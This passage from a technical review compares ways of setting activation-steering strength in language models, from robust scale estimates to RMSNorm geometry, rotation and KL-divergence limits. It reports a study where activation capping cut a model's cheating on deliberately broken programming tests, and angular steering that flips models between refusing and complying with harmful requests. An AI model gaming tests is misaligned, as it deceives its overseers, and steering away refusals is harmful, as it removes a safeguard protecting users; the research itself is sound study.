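The accuracy changes come from 914 separate tasks and are all within the five-point limit. So, at least on this benchmark, a strength expressed in MADs can have a strong effect with only a modest loss of accuracy. But the loss stayed modest mostly because of the capability limit. The selected strengths differ by a factor of eight, although the three scales differ by a factor of only 1.5, which matters for whether a strength can transfer between models. The researchers attribute the small effect of steering in Ministral to the low strength that the limit allowed. In Qwen, the selected strength was the largest in the grid,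 so the best value may have been higher.

PRISM gives little evidence that the MAD was necessary. Every calibration activation came from the last input token, so the sample contained no start tokens, and an ordinary standard deviation might have been similar. But the researchers applied the step to every token in the input and the answer, so the scale describes only one of the many positions they steered.

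The MAD's low efficiency was not a serious problem either. With 175 independent inputs, its relative error would be about 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the standard deviation. If translations of the same scenario added no information, leaving 35 independent values, the figures would be about 20 and 12 per cent. Each strength in the grid is double the one before, so these errors are small by comparison.

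Bonás and colleagues also used one value of σ for every direction in a given model, including the random control directions. This makes the comparison fair in one sense, because at α = 4 a random vector and the real vector have the same step length. But α is a number of MADs only along the reference direction, since the projections onto a random direction could have a wider or narrower spread.

### Percentile ranges and caps

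Another way to limit the effect of outliers is to take the unit of strength directly from percentiles. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* does this in tests of whether gender or race affects a model's decisions. The method first gives each validation input a score s, the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two ends of a concept, such as female and male. It splits the inputs by the sign of that score, and then computes

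k = | (ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) / (s⁺ − s⁻) |

where ρ⁺ and s⁺ are the 90th percentiles of the projections and the scores in the positive group, and ρ⁻ and s⁻ are the 10th percentiles in the negative group. If the projections run from −4 to 6 between these percentiles and the scores from −0.7 to 0.8, then k is 10/1.5, or about 6.7. A coefficient of 1 then moves the activation by 6.7 units.

Up to a tenth of the positive group can have extremely large projections without making ρ⁺ extremely large. The percentiles still depend on the choice of validation texts, and the paper concedes that these texts may not represent the inputs in a real audit. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, race vectors from two different data sets gave sensitivities of 19.7 and 4.6 on the same conviction task. The paper suggests that the gap arose because the vectors came from different layers and had different scales.

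Percentiles can also limit a projection instead of setting a step. Activation capping leaves a token alone unless its projection p exceeds a threshold τ, and then moves it back to the threshold:

h′ = h − max(0, p − τ) · u

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) took this operation from Lu and colleagues' work on the default personas of language models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, they applied it to Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks with deliberately broken tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. The direction u pointed from reasoning that declined to cheat towards reasoning that cheated. To check the model's ability, they also measured how often it solved the original tasks with sound tests. They ran each setting 60 times.

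| Intervention along u | Cheating rate (%) | Solve rate on original tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 75 |
| Cap at 0 | 10 | 75 |
| Cap at −8 | 3 | 77 |
| Cap at −16 | 0 | 73 |
| Add −2 to every token | 3 | 72 |
| Add −8 to every token | 0 | 70 |

Capping reduced cheating with no clear loss of ability, but simple addition did about as well. Their solve rates all fall within the 90 per cent confidence interval for the unsteered solve rate, which runs from 65 to 83 per cent. The highest solve rate with no cheating, 82 per cent, came from adding a vector trained by gradient descent.

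Capping should disturb the activations less, because it leaves most tokens unchanged. Meek and colleagues measured this disturbance with the Mahalanobis distance. They estimated its covariance matrix from reasoning tokens only, which kept start tokens from inflating it.

The researchers' thresholds were raw projection values, chosen by comparing the distributions of different kinds of reasoning. A value such as −8 has no meaning in another model, and even in the same model they had to choose new thresholds for questions outside programming. A percentile is easier to transfer, and it is robust. In the calibration set with ten values at 300, the 95th percentile is 1.75, close to the 1.64 of clean data. The equivalent threshold computed from the mean and standard deviation would be about 52, which is too high a cap to ever affect an ordinary token.

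A robust threshold does not protect outlying tokens from large changes. Capping a projection of 300 at 1.75 moves the token by about 298 units, much further than any other token. The sensitivity audit has a similar problem, because it removes each token's existing projection before adding the new one. Meek and colleagues avoided the problem by steering only the model's generated reasoning, so they never capped the start token.

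### Comparing one unit with another

PRISM, the sensitivity audit and the capping experiments each used only one kind of scale. None of them compared a robust estimator with the standard deviation using the same vector and calibration set, so they cannot show that steering works better with a robust unit.

A direct comparison would need careful design, because α and the unit of strength affect the model only through their product. If an experimenter tunes α separately for each unit on a fine enough grid, every unit will give the same step length and behaviour. The choice of unit matters only when α stays fixed while something else changes, such as the layer, attention head or calibration set.

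The choice of estimator can also matter when the grid is coarse. On the contaminated calibration set, PRISM's grid of 0.25 to 8 would give steps from 0.25 to 8.1 with the MAD. With the standard deviation, they would run from 7.5 to 239, so the search would miss almost all of the gentler settings.

### Robust estimation of the steering vector

The steering vector is usually a difference of means, and a mean has a breakdown point of zero, so bad examples in the contrast data could damage the vector as well as its scale. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* by deliberately corrupting the data. They built vectors for six behaviours, including power-seeking and a preference for short-term rewards, from 800 contrastive pairs each, in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Steering mostly withstood corruption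 of 10 to 20 per cent of the pairs but could deteriorate sharply beyond that.

The type of corruption mattered more than the amount. When the researchers replaced pairs with sentences of random characters, the vector became shorter but kept almost exactly the same direction. This happens because if a share ε of both the positive and the negative examples comes from the same unrelated distribution, its contribution cancels in the subtraction, leaving an expected vector of (1 − ε)v.

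Swapping the labels of a share ε of the pairs shortens the vector faster, to (1 − 2ε)v. Swapping 20 per cent of the labels leaves 60 per cent of the length, and swapping 40 per cent leaves 20 per cent. Steering became clearly weaker for most behaviours once more than 20 per cent of the labels were wrong.

A shorter vector is a problem of scale for someone who adds the raw mean difference with a fixed α, because the step shrinks with the vector. Someone who rescales the vector to length 1 and sets the step in separate units would hardly be affected. Anderson and colleagues likewise observe that a method able to tune its own steering length would be almost immune to this kind of corruption.

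Changing the unit of strength cannot correct a vector that points in the wrong direction. The researchers produced such vectors by replacing some of the pairs with examples of a different behaviour. Suppose 30 per cent of the pairs are replaced, and the other behaviour's vector, w, has the same length as the intended vector, v, and a cosine similarity of −0.67 with it, as was the case for one pair of behaviours in the study. The resulting vector, 0.7v + 0.3w, has half the intended component along v and points about 24 degrees away from v. In the experiments, this kind of corruption weakened the intended behaviour and also introduced the other one.

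Anderson and colleagues replaced each mean with an estimator by Lee and Valiant. It uses the ordinary mean to find the central part of the data, gives points outside that part less weight the farther away they are, and averages again. When up to 30 per cent of the data was corrupted with random text, the resulting vectors steered as well as clean ones. With swapped labels, they came close to clean performance except at 40 per cent corruption. The estimator was less reliable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one, because the bad examples were then hard to tell from good ones. On uncorrupted data it changed almost nothing, so there is little reason not to use it.

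Most of the other robust estimators of the mean that the researchers tried did not help. Estimating a vector robustly is much harder than estimating the spread of a single projection, for which sorting the values is enough. The theory generally requires many more examples than coordinates, but the researchers had 800 pairs for vectors with thousands of coordinates. Lugosi and Mendelson proved that a multivariate version of the trimmed mean achieves the best possible accuracy, but computing it directly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

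These experiments dealt with bad examples, which are a different problem from massive activations in good examples. A massive activation with nearly the same value in both halves of every pair cancels in the subtraction, but it can still inflate a standard deviation computed over mixed tokens.

### Where robust estimators fail

The MAD is zero whenever more than half of the projections are identical. This is usually the case for a sparse-autoencoder feature, which is exactly zero on most tokens. For example, a feature that is zero on 60 per cent of tokens and spread evenly between 0 and 10 on the rest has a standard deviation of 3.1. Its interquartile range gives an estimate of 2.8, but its MAD is zero, so the step length is zero for every α.

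The other robust estimators also fail as the feature becomes rarer. The interquartile range gives zero for a feature that is active on fewer than 25 per cent of tokens, and the 5 per cent trimmed and winsorised estimates give zero below 5 per cent. Qₙ fails at about the same point as the MAD. An experimenter can avoid this by measuring the scale only on tokens where the feature is active, or by using the largest recorded activation, as Guo and colleagues did in some of their tests. Neither measures spread over all tokens, so "two units" then means something different.

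Projections onto an ordinary steering vector are rarely exactly zero, but they can fall into two clusters, particularly when the calibration set mixes examples with and without the target behaviour. Suppose two equal clusters are centred on −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall standard deviation is √26, or about 5.1. The median is near 0 and the typical distance from it is about 5, so the scaled MAD is about 7.4 and gives a larger step than the standard deviation does. Qₙ is only about 2.1, because it depends on the closest quarter of all pairs, and the two points in each of those pairs come from the same cluster.

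The balance between the clusters matters even more. If 60 per cent of the projections belong to the lower cluster, the median moves into that cluster and the MAD drops to 2.9, while the standard deviation barely changes, from 5.1 to 5.0. Two experimenters using the MAD with slightly different mixtures of examples could therefore get units that differ by a factor of 2.5. In data like these, the distance between the two cluster means is a more stable unit than either estimator.

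Skewed data cause milder errors. For an exponential distribution, whose values start at zero and tail off to the right, the MAD is only 0.71 times the standard deviation. About 6 per cent of valid values lie more than three MADs above the median, compared with 0.13 per cent for a normal distribution. Parlak, Saluja and Mejia (2025), in *Robust normality transformation and outlier detection in diverse distributions*, used the median and MAD to flag outliers in simulated data. The method failed in skewed distributions, and also when a substantial share of the data was contaminated. A high breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate stays finite, so it can still be inaccurate. With 20 per cent of the values at 300 and the rest standard normal, the MAD is 1.38 rather than 1.

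Rare values may be real signal, and a step of a few MADs would then be too short. This is the most serious objection to robust estimators and the best argument for the standard deviation.

We cannot tell from the projections alone whether extreme values are signal or artefact. Lugosi and Mendelson make a closely related argument in their proof of the limits of robust estimation. If an adversary clips the largest values in a sample, no procedure can distinguish the result from a clean sample from a distribution with shorter tails. They show how serious this can be with a variable that is zero except on a small share η of occasions, when it takes the values ±σ/√η, so that those rare values account for all of its variance.

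For a language model, however, the experimenter can look up the token behind each extreme projection. If the largest values occur on start tokens and punctuation regardless of the text's subject, they are artefacts for the purpose of steering, and either a robust estimator or a cleaner sample will remove their influence. If they occur on the words that express the concept, a small MAD is misleading, and an upper percentile of the projections on those words is a better guide to the step size.

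## The case for scaling by activation length or by angle

The standard deviation and the MAD both depend on a calibration set, and the choice of tokens in it can matter as much as the choice of estimator. A step proportional to the activation's own length needs no calibration set:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

Here v̂ is the steering vector rescaled to length 1, so α is the step as a fraction of the activation's length. With α = 0.1, an activation of length 40 moves by 4 and one of length 400 moves by 40.

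### Three ways to measure the length

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scales the steering vector by each token's own activation length, as in the formula, because lengths vary with depth and between model families. It searches α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) also say that a fixed α is hard to tune because activations grow from layer to layer.

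A second version uses one length for the whole layer, such as the average that Raj uses to report relative strength. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) use a third version, the root mean square of the tokens' activation lengths in each calibration prompt. They then add the same vector at every prompt position.

These versions agree when all tokens have similar lengths, but a start token can make them give different step sizes. In a prompt with 99 tokens of length 42 and a start token of length 1,490, the figures used earlier for Llama 2 13B, the average length is 56 and the root mean square is 155, because squaring gives the start token more weight. A "10 per cent" step is then 13 per cent of an ordinary token's length under the average and 37 per cent under the root mean square. If each step is scaled by the token's own length, it is exactly 10 per cent, because the start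 token's length affects only its own step.

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show how a fixed α can mislead. They steered models towards concepts such as Paris and measured how much the probability of words for each concept rose. With unscaled vectors and a fixed α and layer, steering seemed to work better in larger Qwen3 models, across sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the length of the vectors ranged from 12 to 27 per cent of the activation's length, with no consistent relation to model size.

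The trend was no longer significant once Wu and colleagues set each step as a fraction of the activation's length and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts. But a better measure of the effect also removed the trend on its own, even with unscaled steps, so unequal steps were only part of the problem.

### What RMSNorm does to the step

The best argument for a proportional step comes from RMSNorm. Suppose v̂ is perpendicular to h, which is nearly true of two random directions in thousands of dimensions. After a step of length s, the activation has length √(‖h‖² + s²). RMSNorm divides by this length and multiplies by √d, so without the learned gains the next layer receives

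RMSNorm(h + sv̂) = √d · (h + sv̂) / √(‖h‖² + s²)

The component along v̂ is √d · s / √(‖h‖² + s²). With 4,096 coordinates, a fixed step of 10 gives a component of 15.5 when the activation has length 40, but only 1.6 when it has length 400.

Setting s = α‖h‖ makes ‖h‖ cancel, and the component becomes

√d · α / √(1 + α²)

A step of 10 per cent now gives 6.4 in both cases. The normalised activation turns through the same angle, arctan α, and moves the same distance. The gains don't change this, because they multiply each coordinate by a factor that doesn't depend on ‖h‖.

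If v̂ is not perpendicular to h, the displacement also depends on the cosine between them, but ‖h‖ still cancels.

| α | Angle turned | Component along v̂ after RMSNorm | Share of the original component that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 6.4 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 28.6 | 89.4% |
| 1 | 45.0° | 45.3 | 70.7% |
| 2 | 63.4° | 57.2 | 44.7% |

The component along v̂ grows more and more slowly and can never exceed √d, which is 64 here. Large steps mostly remove what was there before. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves a related result: the combined output of all later layers stays bounded however large α becomes, because those layers take normalised activations as input. The added vector is unbounded, so at extreme strengths the final activation points almost along v̂ whatever the prompt.

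The standard deviation across the coordinates of h is about ‖h‖/√d, so a step of 10 per cent of ‖h‖ equals 6.4 standard deviations in a model with 4,096 coordinates and 9.1 in a model with 8,192. A strength held fixed as a percentage of ‖h‖ therefore grows in standard deviations as models get wider, and one held fixed in standard deviations shrinks as a percentage.

### Equal displacements with unequal effects

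The effect of a constant displacement varies because layers and directions differ in how much they influence the output. When Wu and colleagues steered two-thirds of the way through each of the five Qwen3 models, with a step as long as the activation itself, the share of concepts that passed their test ranged from 25 to 88 per cent across models. Using other concepts to choose the layer and strength raised the range to 71–100 per cent. The chosen layer was about four-fifths of the way through every model.

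Directions within one layer also need different coefficients. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered with 100 sparse-autoencoder features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and looked for the smallest coefficient at which each raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. That coefficient ranged from 2 to 10 for 88 features, and the other 12 did not reach the threshold even at 20. The features all acted on the same layer, so differences in activation length cannot explain the range. Features whose directions resembled those of many others tended to need smaller coefficients, probably because steering with one also activates the features similar to it.

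La Cava and Tagarelli applied a 10 per cent step along a direction for morally good past conduct to eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probability of the morally better choice rose by 17.1 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and by 0.8 points in Qwen2.5 7B. The gap is partly due to measuring the change in percentage points, since the same step multiplied the odds of that choice by about 12 in Qwen.

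Steering lowered scores on six benchmarks by 0.92 per cent on average, and random vectors of the same length lowered them by 0.95 per cent. At this strength, the small loss in general ability seems to depend more on the vector's length than on its direction.

### One large coordinate

The RMSNorm argument treats the activation as a single arrow, so it overlooks what happens when one coordinate accounts for most of the length. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 300 and the others of size 1. Its length is

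‖h‖ = √(300² + 4,095) ≈ 307

but without the outlier it would be only √4,095, or about 64. A "10 per cent" step has a length of 30.7. If none of it falls on the outlier coordinate, it is about 48 per cent of everything else in the activation. The whole activation turns by 5.7 degrees, as the formula predicts, while the part without the outlier turns by about 26 degrees.

RMSNorm preserves this imbalance because it divides every coordinate by 4.8. The ordinary coordinates shrink from 1 to 0.21, and the outlier shrinks to about 63. The step still adds a component of 6.4, but the ordinary coordinates now have a combined length of 13.4 instead of 64.

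Whether 10 or 48 per cent better describes the size of the step depends on how much the outlier affects the next layer. If the learned gain for that coordinate is 0.01 and the other gains are 1, the outlier shrinks to 0.6 and contributes little to the layer's input, so the step is effectively 48 per cent of that input. If the outlier strongly affects the layer, 10 per cent is more accurate. An experimenter could check by applying the gains to both the step and the activation before comparing their lengths.

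Using each token's own activation length therefore prevents outliers on one token from inflating the step for another, but a token's own outliers still inflate its step. In an extreme case, the start token of Llama 2 13B, a 10 per cent step has a length of 149, about 3.5 times the length of an ordinary token's activation. Steering only the generated tokens avoids that case, but outlier dimensions can affect those tokens too.

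### Steering by rotation

Vu and Nguyen argue that if only direction survives normalisation, the natural measure of strength is an angle. They rotate activations within a fixed plane defined by two perpendicular unit vectors. The first, b₁, is a refusal direction. To find it, they take the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at every layer, and keep the one most similar to those from other layers. The second, b₂, comes from the main way these directions vary between layers.

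Let p be the part of h that lies in the plane. Rotating it to a target angle θ gives

h′ = h − p + ‖p‖ (b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ)

A variant called Adaptive Angular Steering rotates only those activations that already point towards refusal. Vu and Nguyen tested it on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in 10-degree steps around the circle. The models refused harmful requests over one arc and complied over the opposite one. Scores on general benchmarks mostly stayed close to those of the unsteered models, although Qwen2.5 3B did worse between 160 and 280 degrees. When they rotated every activation, the two 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text.

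An angle has the practical advantage of a bounded range, since 360 degrees covers every setting. But θ rotates only p, the activation's component in the plane of rotation, so the whole activation h can move by at most 2‖p‖. If p is a tenth as long as h, a half-turn of p moves h by 20 per cent of its length and turns it by only about 11.5 degrees. The same θ can therefore have a much stronger effect for one concept than for another.

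This may explain why rotation did poorly in the comparison in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. On a 100-point scale for expressing a target emotion, Llama 3.1 8B scored 16.5 without steering, 18.1 with Angular Steering and 58.6 with an ordinary difference of means. The pattern was similar in Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The paper did not report how much of each activation lay in the rotation plane, so a poor choice of plane could also explain the result.

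*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) argues that small models produce incoherent text for a different reason, which is that the rotation formula above fails to preserve the activation's length. This appears to be a mistake, because the part outside the plane does not change, the part inside keeps its length ‖p‖, and the two remain perpendicular. The paper's own method did produce more stable text in eight models, but the improvement more likely came from two other changes. The method rotates activations by a set angle instead of to a set angle, and it steers only the layers where the two classes of prompt project onto the steering direction with opposite signs.

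### Separating angle from length

Several methods keep the activation's length fixed. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) restores the original length after each edit, on the grounds that lengths at a given layer vary little between inputs. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether keeping the length fixed helps.

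They used seven models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and steered for truthfulness, sentiment and low toxicity at a layer three-quarters of the way through. With u as the unit steering direction, they wrote each activation as

h = r (c u + √(1 − c²) w)

where r is its length, c is its cosine with the steering direction, and w is a unit vector perpendicular to u. Steering can change c, r or both.

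Almost all the information about the concepts was in the direction of the activations. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a linear probe for sentiment was 92.5 per cent accurate on raw activations and 92.4 per cent accurate after they were rescaled to length 1. A probe given only the length was 53.4 per cent accurate, close to guessing.

The researchers then compared two ways of bringing every token to the same target cosine, γ. Spherical steering turns the activation and keeps its length. Matched addition adds a multiple of u chosen separately for each token:

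s = r ( γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c )

For a token whose activation starts perpendicular to u, this step is γ/√(1 − γ²) times the activation's length, the same relation as in the RMSNorm calculation. A target of γ = 0.1 requires a step of 10 per cent of that length. A target of γ = 0.7 requires a step of 98 per cent and also makes the activation 40 per cent longer.

The two methods give each token's activation the same direction and differ only in the length they give it. At low strengths they performed similarly. At high strengths, spherical steering raised perplexity much more and usually lowered MMLU accuracy further.

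To isolate the effect of length, Aparin and Gaintseva repeated spherical steering and multiplied the result by a constant between 0.9 and 1.2. The perplexities below are relative to the unsteered model, and the last column gives the improvement on the target behaviour.

| Target cosine | Equivalent step from perpendicular | Perplexity, length × 0.9 | Perplexity, length kept | Perplexity, length × 1.2 | Improvement, length kept (points) |
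|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 31% | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 98% | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 |

At the strongest setting, lengthening the activation by 20 per cent nearly halved the perplexity, but it was still 83.5 times normal, which makes the text unusable. Steering had achieved most of its benefit by a cosine of 0.3, where length made almost no difference. For moderate steering, the choice of angle therefore matters much more than whether length is preserved.

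Two further comparisons count against the idea that preserving length keeps a model stable. In both, each method used one strength for all tokens, set so that the average cosine was the same across methods. Restoring the original length after ordinary addition made little difference to performance. A fixed rotation, which also preserves length, caused far higher perplexity than addition with restored length. The last two methods distribute the turning differently across tokens, so damaging changes to individual tokens can occur even when the average angle is the same.

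Even the angle and length together don't fully describe an intervention. When Aparin and Gaintseva held both fixed and turned the remaining part of the activation by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), perplexity rose by a further 22 to 23 per cent. The increase was larger when they turned it towards directions in which activations normally vary a lot.

It may seem odd that length matters when RMSNorm removes it. Lengthening an activation does not change the proportions of its contents, and the next layer receives the same normalised vector. This counts against Aparin and Gaintseva's suggestion that a longer activation has more room for information other than the steered concept.

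A more direct explanation is that each later layer adds its output to the unnormalised residual stream, so the activation's length still matters. If an activation is perpendicular to the steering vector, spherical steering to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks its original component by 29 per cent, which makes later outputs larger relative to that component. Matched addition leaves the component at its original size. Massive activations could make the mismatch worse, because late layers write values to cancel them, and those values may be too large if steering has already shrunk the outlier. The experiments did not test either mechanism.

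### The length of the contrast as a unit

Steering strength can be measured in multiples of the unscaled steering vector's length, as ordinary contrastive steering already does. For a vector built as a difference of means, one unit is the distance between the model's average activations with and without the target concept.

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, chose this unit for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. Zhou wanted the model to be more willing to label earthquake-damaged buildings as unsafe, so he or she built a steering vector from photographs of frightening and neutral scenes and added it at layers 22 to 24. Activations there had average lengths of 244 to 391, while the contrasts between the two kinds of scene had lengths of 33 to 59. A step of one activation length would have been about seven times as large as one contrast, and Zhou expected it to produce degenerate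 text.

This is a good reason not to set α = 1 under the activation-length rule, but it doesn't count against the rule itself. Zhou eventually chose half a contrast, which is about 7 per cent of the activation's length and would be an ordinary setting for someone who scales by activation length. The contrast unit does make it easier to see why 7 per cent is a substantial push and 100 per cent is an extreme one.

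A step of one contrast (α = 1) was still too strong. In Zhou's test, it cut the model's average accuracy at sorting scenes into four emotional categories from 61 to 34 per cent. At α = 0.5, accuracy met Zhou's minimum of 85 per cent of the original value. The sadness vector had no usable setting, because every strength from 0.5 upwards made the model label nearly every image as sad.

Steering at three consecutive layers may explain part of this. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so the three vectors add up. If they point in nearly the same direction and the layers between leave them intact, their total by layer 24 would be two to three times the contrast measured there at α = 1, and 1 to 1.5 times at α = 0.5.

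At the chosen strength, the fear vector raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model identified from 27.0 to 75.7 per cent. A random vector of the same length had no significant effect. The steered model also gave more false alarms and did not get better at telling unsafe buildings from the others.

Contrast length is less sensitive to outliers than activation length, because massive activations largely cancel in the subtraction. But it depends on which examples the experimenter chooses. Mild examples of fear would give a shorter contrast than extreme ones, and mislabelled examples shorten it further, so α = 1 can give different steering strengths on different data sets.

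Contrast length and activation length can also be used together. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) switched models between languages and measured each step in multiples of the average distance between the two languages along the steering direction. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, a step of two such distances towards English reduced the share of Chinese characters in the output from 89 to 0.3 per cent. Srivastav also recorded each step as a fraction of the activation's length, and used that fraction to match strengths when comparing different kinds of steering vector.

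## The case for setting strength by the model's output

Steps of equal size can change a model's output by very different amounts, so on the output-based view no statistic of the activations is the right unit for step length. Instead, the experimenter should measure the output and choose the step length that changes it by the desired amount. Guo and colleagues proved that activation statistics cannot determine the effect of a step, which supports this view.

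The usual measure is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before steering, P, and after it, P_α:

KL(P ‖ P_α) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / P_α(y) )

The sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary, and it is zero when steering changes nothing. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) approximates the KL divergence for small steps as about half the variance of the changes in the logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities), with each token weighted by its unsteered probability. Doubling a small step therefore roughly quadruples the divergence.

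Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and steering raises the logit of one of them by 0.2. The KL divergence between the steered and unsteered distributions is 0.005. If one token had started with a probability of 0.99, the same change in logits would give a divergence of only about 0.0002.

An outlier coordinate affects this measure only as far as it affects the later layers. The output already reflects the learned gains, so the experimenter doesn't have to decide whether the step in the earlier example, with one coordinate of 300, counts as 10 or 48 per cent.

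### A theory of steering strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* works out how the output should change with α in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The vocabulary is divided into separate concepts, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters, and each context contains tokens from only one of them. A token is more likely to come next if it belongs to the same concept as the context. The model stores a freely learned vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits. It has no attention, layers or normalisation. The theory assumes that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data perfectly.

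The steering vector v is a difference of means between contexts that have the target concept and contexts that don't. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after the first kind of context minus its average after the second. Adding αv to h then gives

P_α(z) ∝ P(z) · e^(αM(z))

so steering multiplies each probability by a factor that depends on M(z), and rescales the results to sum to one.

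For example, suppose that "happy" has M = 2 and an initial probability of 10 per cent, "glad" has M = 1 and 20 per cent, and all other tokens have M = 0.

| α | "happy" (%) | "glad" (%) | Other tokens (%) | Both joy words (%) | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37.3 | 27.4 | 35.3 | 64.7 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 71.5 | 19.3 | 9.2 | 90.8 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 89.5 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 98.4 | 2.61 |

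As α grows, the probability of "glad" rises and then falls. A token gains probability while its M exceeds the average M of the current predictions, and that average rises with α. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it, and only the tokens with the highest M keep rising. This leaves a useful middle range of α, where the concept is likely but several words are still plausible.

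The total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. In the simplest case, where all its tokens have M = m and all others have M = 0, the probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−(αm + c)))

where c is the concept's log-odds before steering. With m = 1.5, a prompt on which the concept starts at 30 per cent needs α = 0.6 to reach 50 per cent, and a prompt on which it starts at 1 per cent needs α = 3.1. A scale estimated once from a calibration set cannot allow for this difference.

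### Why small steps cost so little

The theory also predicts how steering affects cross-entropy, the average error in predicting text. For small α, the increase is

½ · (average variance of M) · α²

with no term proportional to α. The reason is that a perfectly trained model already predicts the data as well as possible, so its cross-entropy is at a minimum when α = 0. At a minimum the slope is zero, and a small step in either direction costs only a second-order amount. In the example above, the variance of M is 0.44, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.22 at α = 1, against an exact value of 0.28.

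The researchers' conclusion that steering necessarily makes a model worse overall is true for a perfectly trained model on the text it learned from, but steering can still improve performance on a narrower task. Li and colleagues' steering, for instance, raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on two factual benchmarks while making it worse at predicting web text.

At extreme strengths, the simplified model puts all its probability on the tokens with the highest M. In a real transformer, only the direction of v matters at these strengths, so the next-token probabilities become the same for every prompt and the cross-entropy levels off. At α = 200, the most likely tokens included "ecstatic" and "laughter" when the researchers steered towards joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" when they steered towards mathematics.

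These results lead to a two-step rule for choosing α:

1. Find the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, either because a few tokens take nearly all the probability or because the output no longer depends on the prompt.
2. Below that strength, choose the α that makes the concept most frequent while keeping a measure of quality, such as the rise in cross-entropy, within a set budget.

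PRISM's limit on lost tool-use accuracy is a budget of the same kind.

### How well real models matched the theory

The researchers tested these predictions on 12 concepts in 11 models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B. The cross-entropy predictions matched the results best. In every model, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text followed a U-shaped curve around α = 0 that flattened at large strengths. The rise and fall of individual tokens also appeared across models, although in early layers the tokens involved were less related to the concept.

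The predicted S-shaped curve was less reliable. The researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked another model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as "partially verified", though more often true than false. Sometimes a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the text degenerated before the concept became dominant. Some of the mismatch arose because Gemma counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as signs of evil, which made the curve rise too early. A stricter prompt removed much of this error.

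The original judge accepted any word linked to the concept, so even gibberish could score high. The two-step rule therefore needs a separate check on quality. The theory predicts the shapes of the curves but not the α at which a given model's curve bends, so the experimenter still has to measure that point.

### The largest strength under a KL limit

One working method sets a limit on the KL divergence and steers as hard as the limit allows. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, used it to steer language-model agents with vectors built from successful and failed attempts at similar tasks. They simplified an earlier procedure by Scalena and colleagues:

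1. Choose a set of candidate strengths and a threshold ε.
2. Compute the next-token probabilities without steering and at each candidate strength.
3. Use the largest candidate for which KL(P ‖ P_α) is at most ε.

With this method, Qwen3-8B's average score on four agent benchmarks rose from 30.6 to 36.3, whereas a fixed difference of means lowered it to 22.8. The two approaches also used different steering vectors, so the comparison doesn't show how much the KL limit contributed.

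A KL limit controls how far the output moves but not whether it moves towards the target. Li and colleagues' 20σ steps along random directions gave a divergence of only 0.02. If divergence grows with the square of the step, a random vector would need a step of about 73σ to match the 0.27 they measured along the difference of means. A KL limit therefore allows very long steps along vectors that have little effect on the output. This is a drawback when steering a model, but it helps when an experimenter wants a control vector that disrupts the output as much as the vector being tested.

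Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, replaced the list of candidates with a formula. They wanted models to write shorter reasoning, so they built a steering vector from 50 pairs of long and short solutions to mathematics problems. Their formula needs two quantities. The first, a, is the length of the change in the logits per unit of α, for a very small step. The second, L, measures how quickly that response changes along the steering direction. The maximum strength follows from solving for x:

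x³ + x² − 4εL²/a⁴ = 0

α_max = (1 − x/4) · (a/L) · x

or zero if this is negative. When L is very small, α_max is close to 2√ε/a, so a vector with twice the effect on the logits gets half the strength. With their threshold of ε = 0.001 and a = 0.1, this gives α = 0.63. Setting L to 0.1 as well lowers it to 0.45.

Azizi and colleagues estimated both quantities from 50 activations, which took a few seconds. Steering shortened the reasoning by up to 67 per cent with no loss of accuracy. But they used the median of a, so the limit is not guaranteed for the more sensitive half of the activations. When L is small, an activation three times as sensitive as the median could exceed the budget by a factor of up to nine.

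### The smallest strength that satisfies a probe

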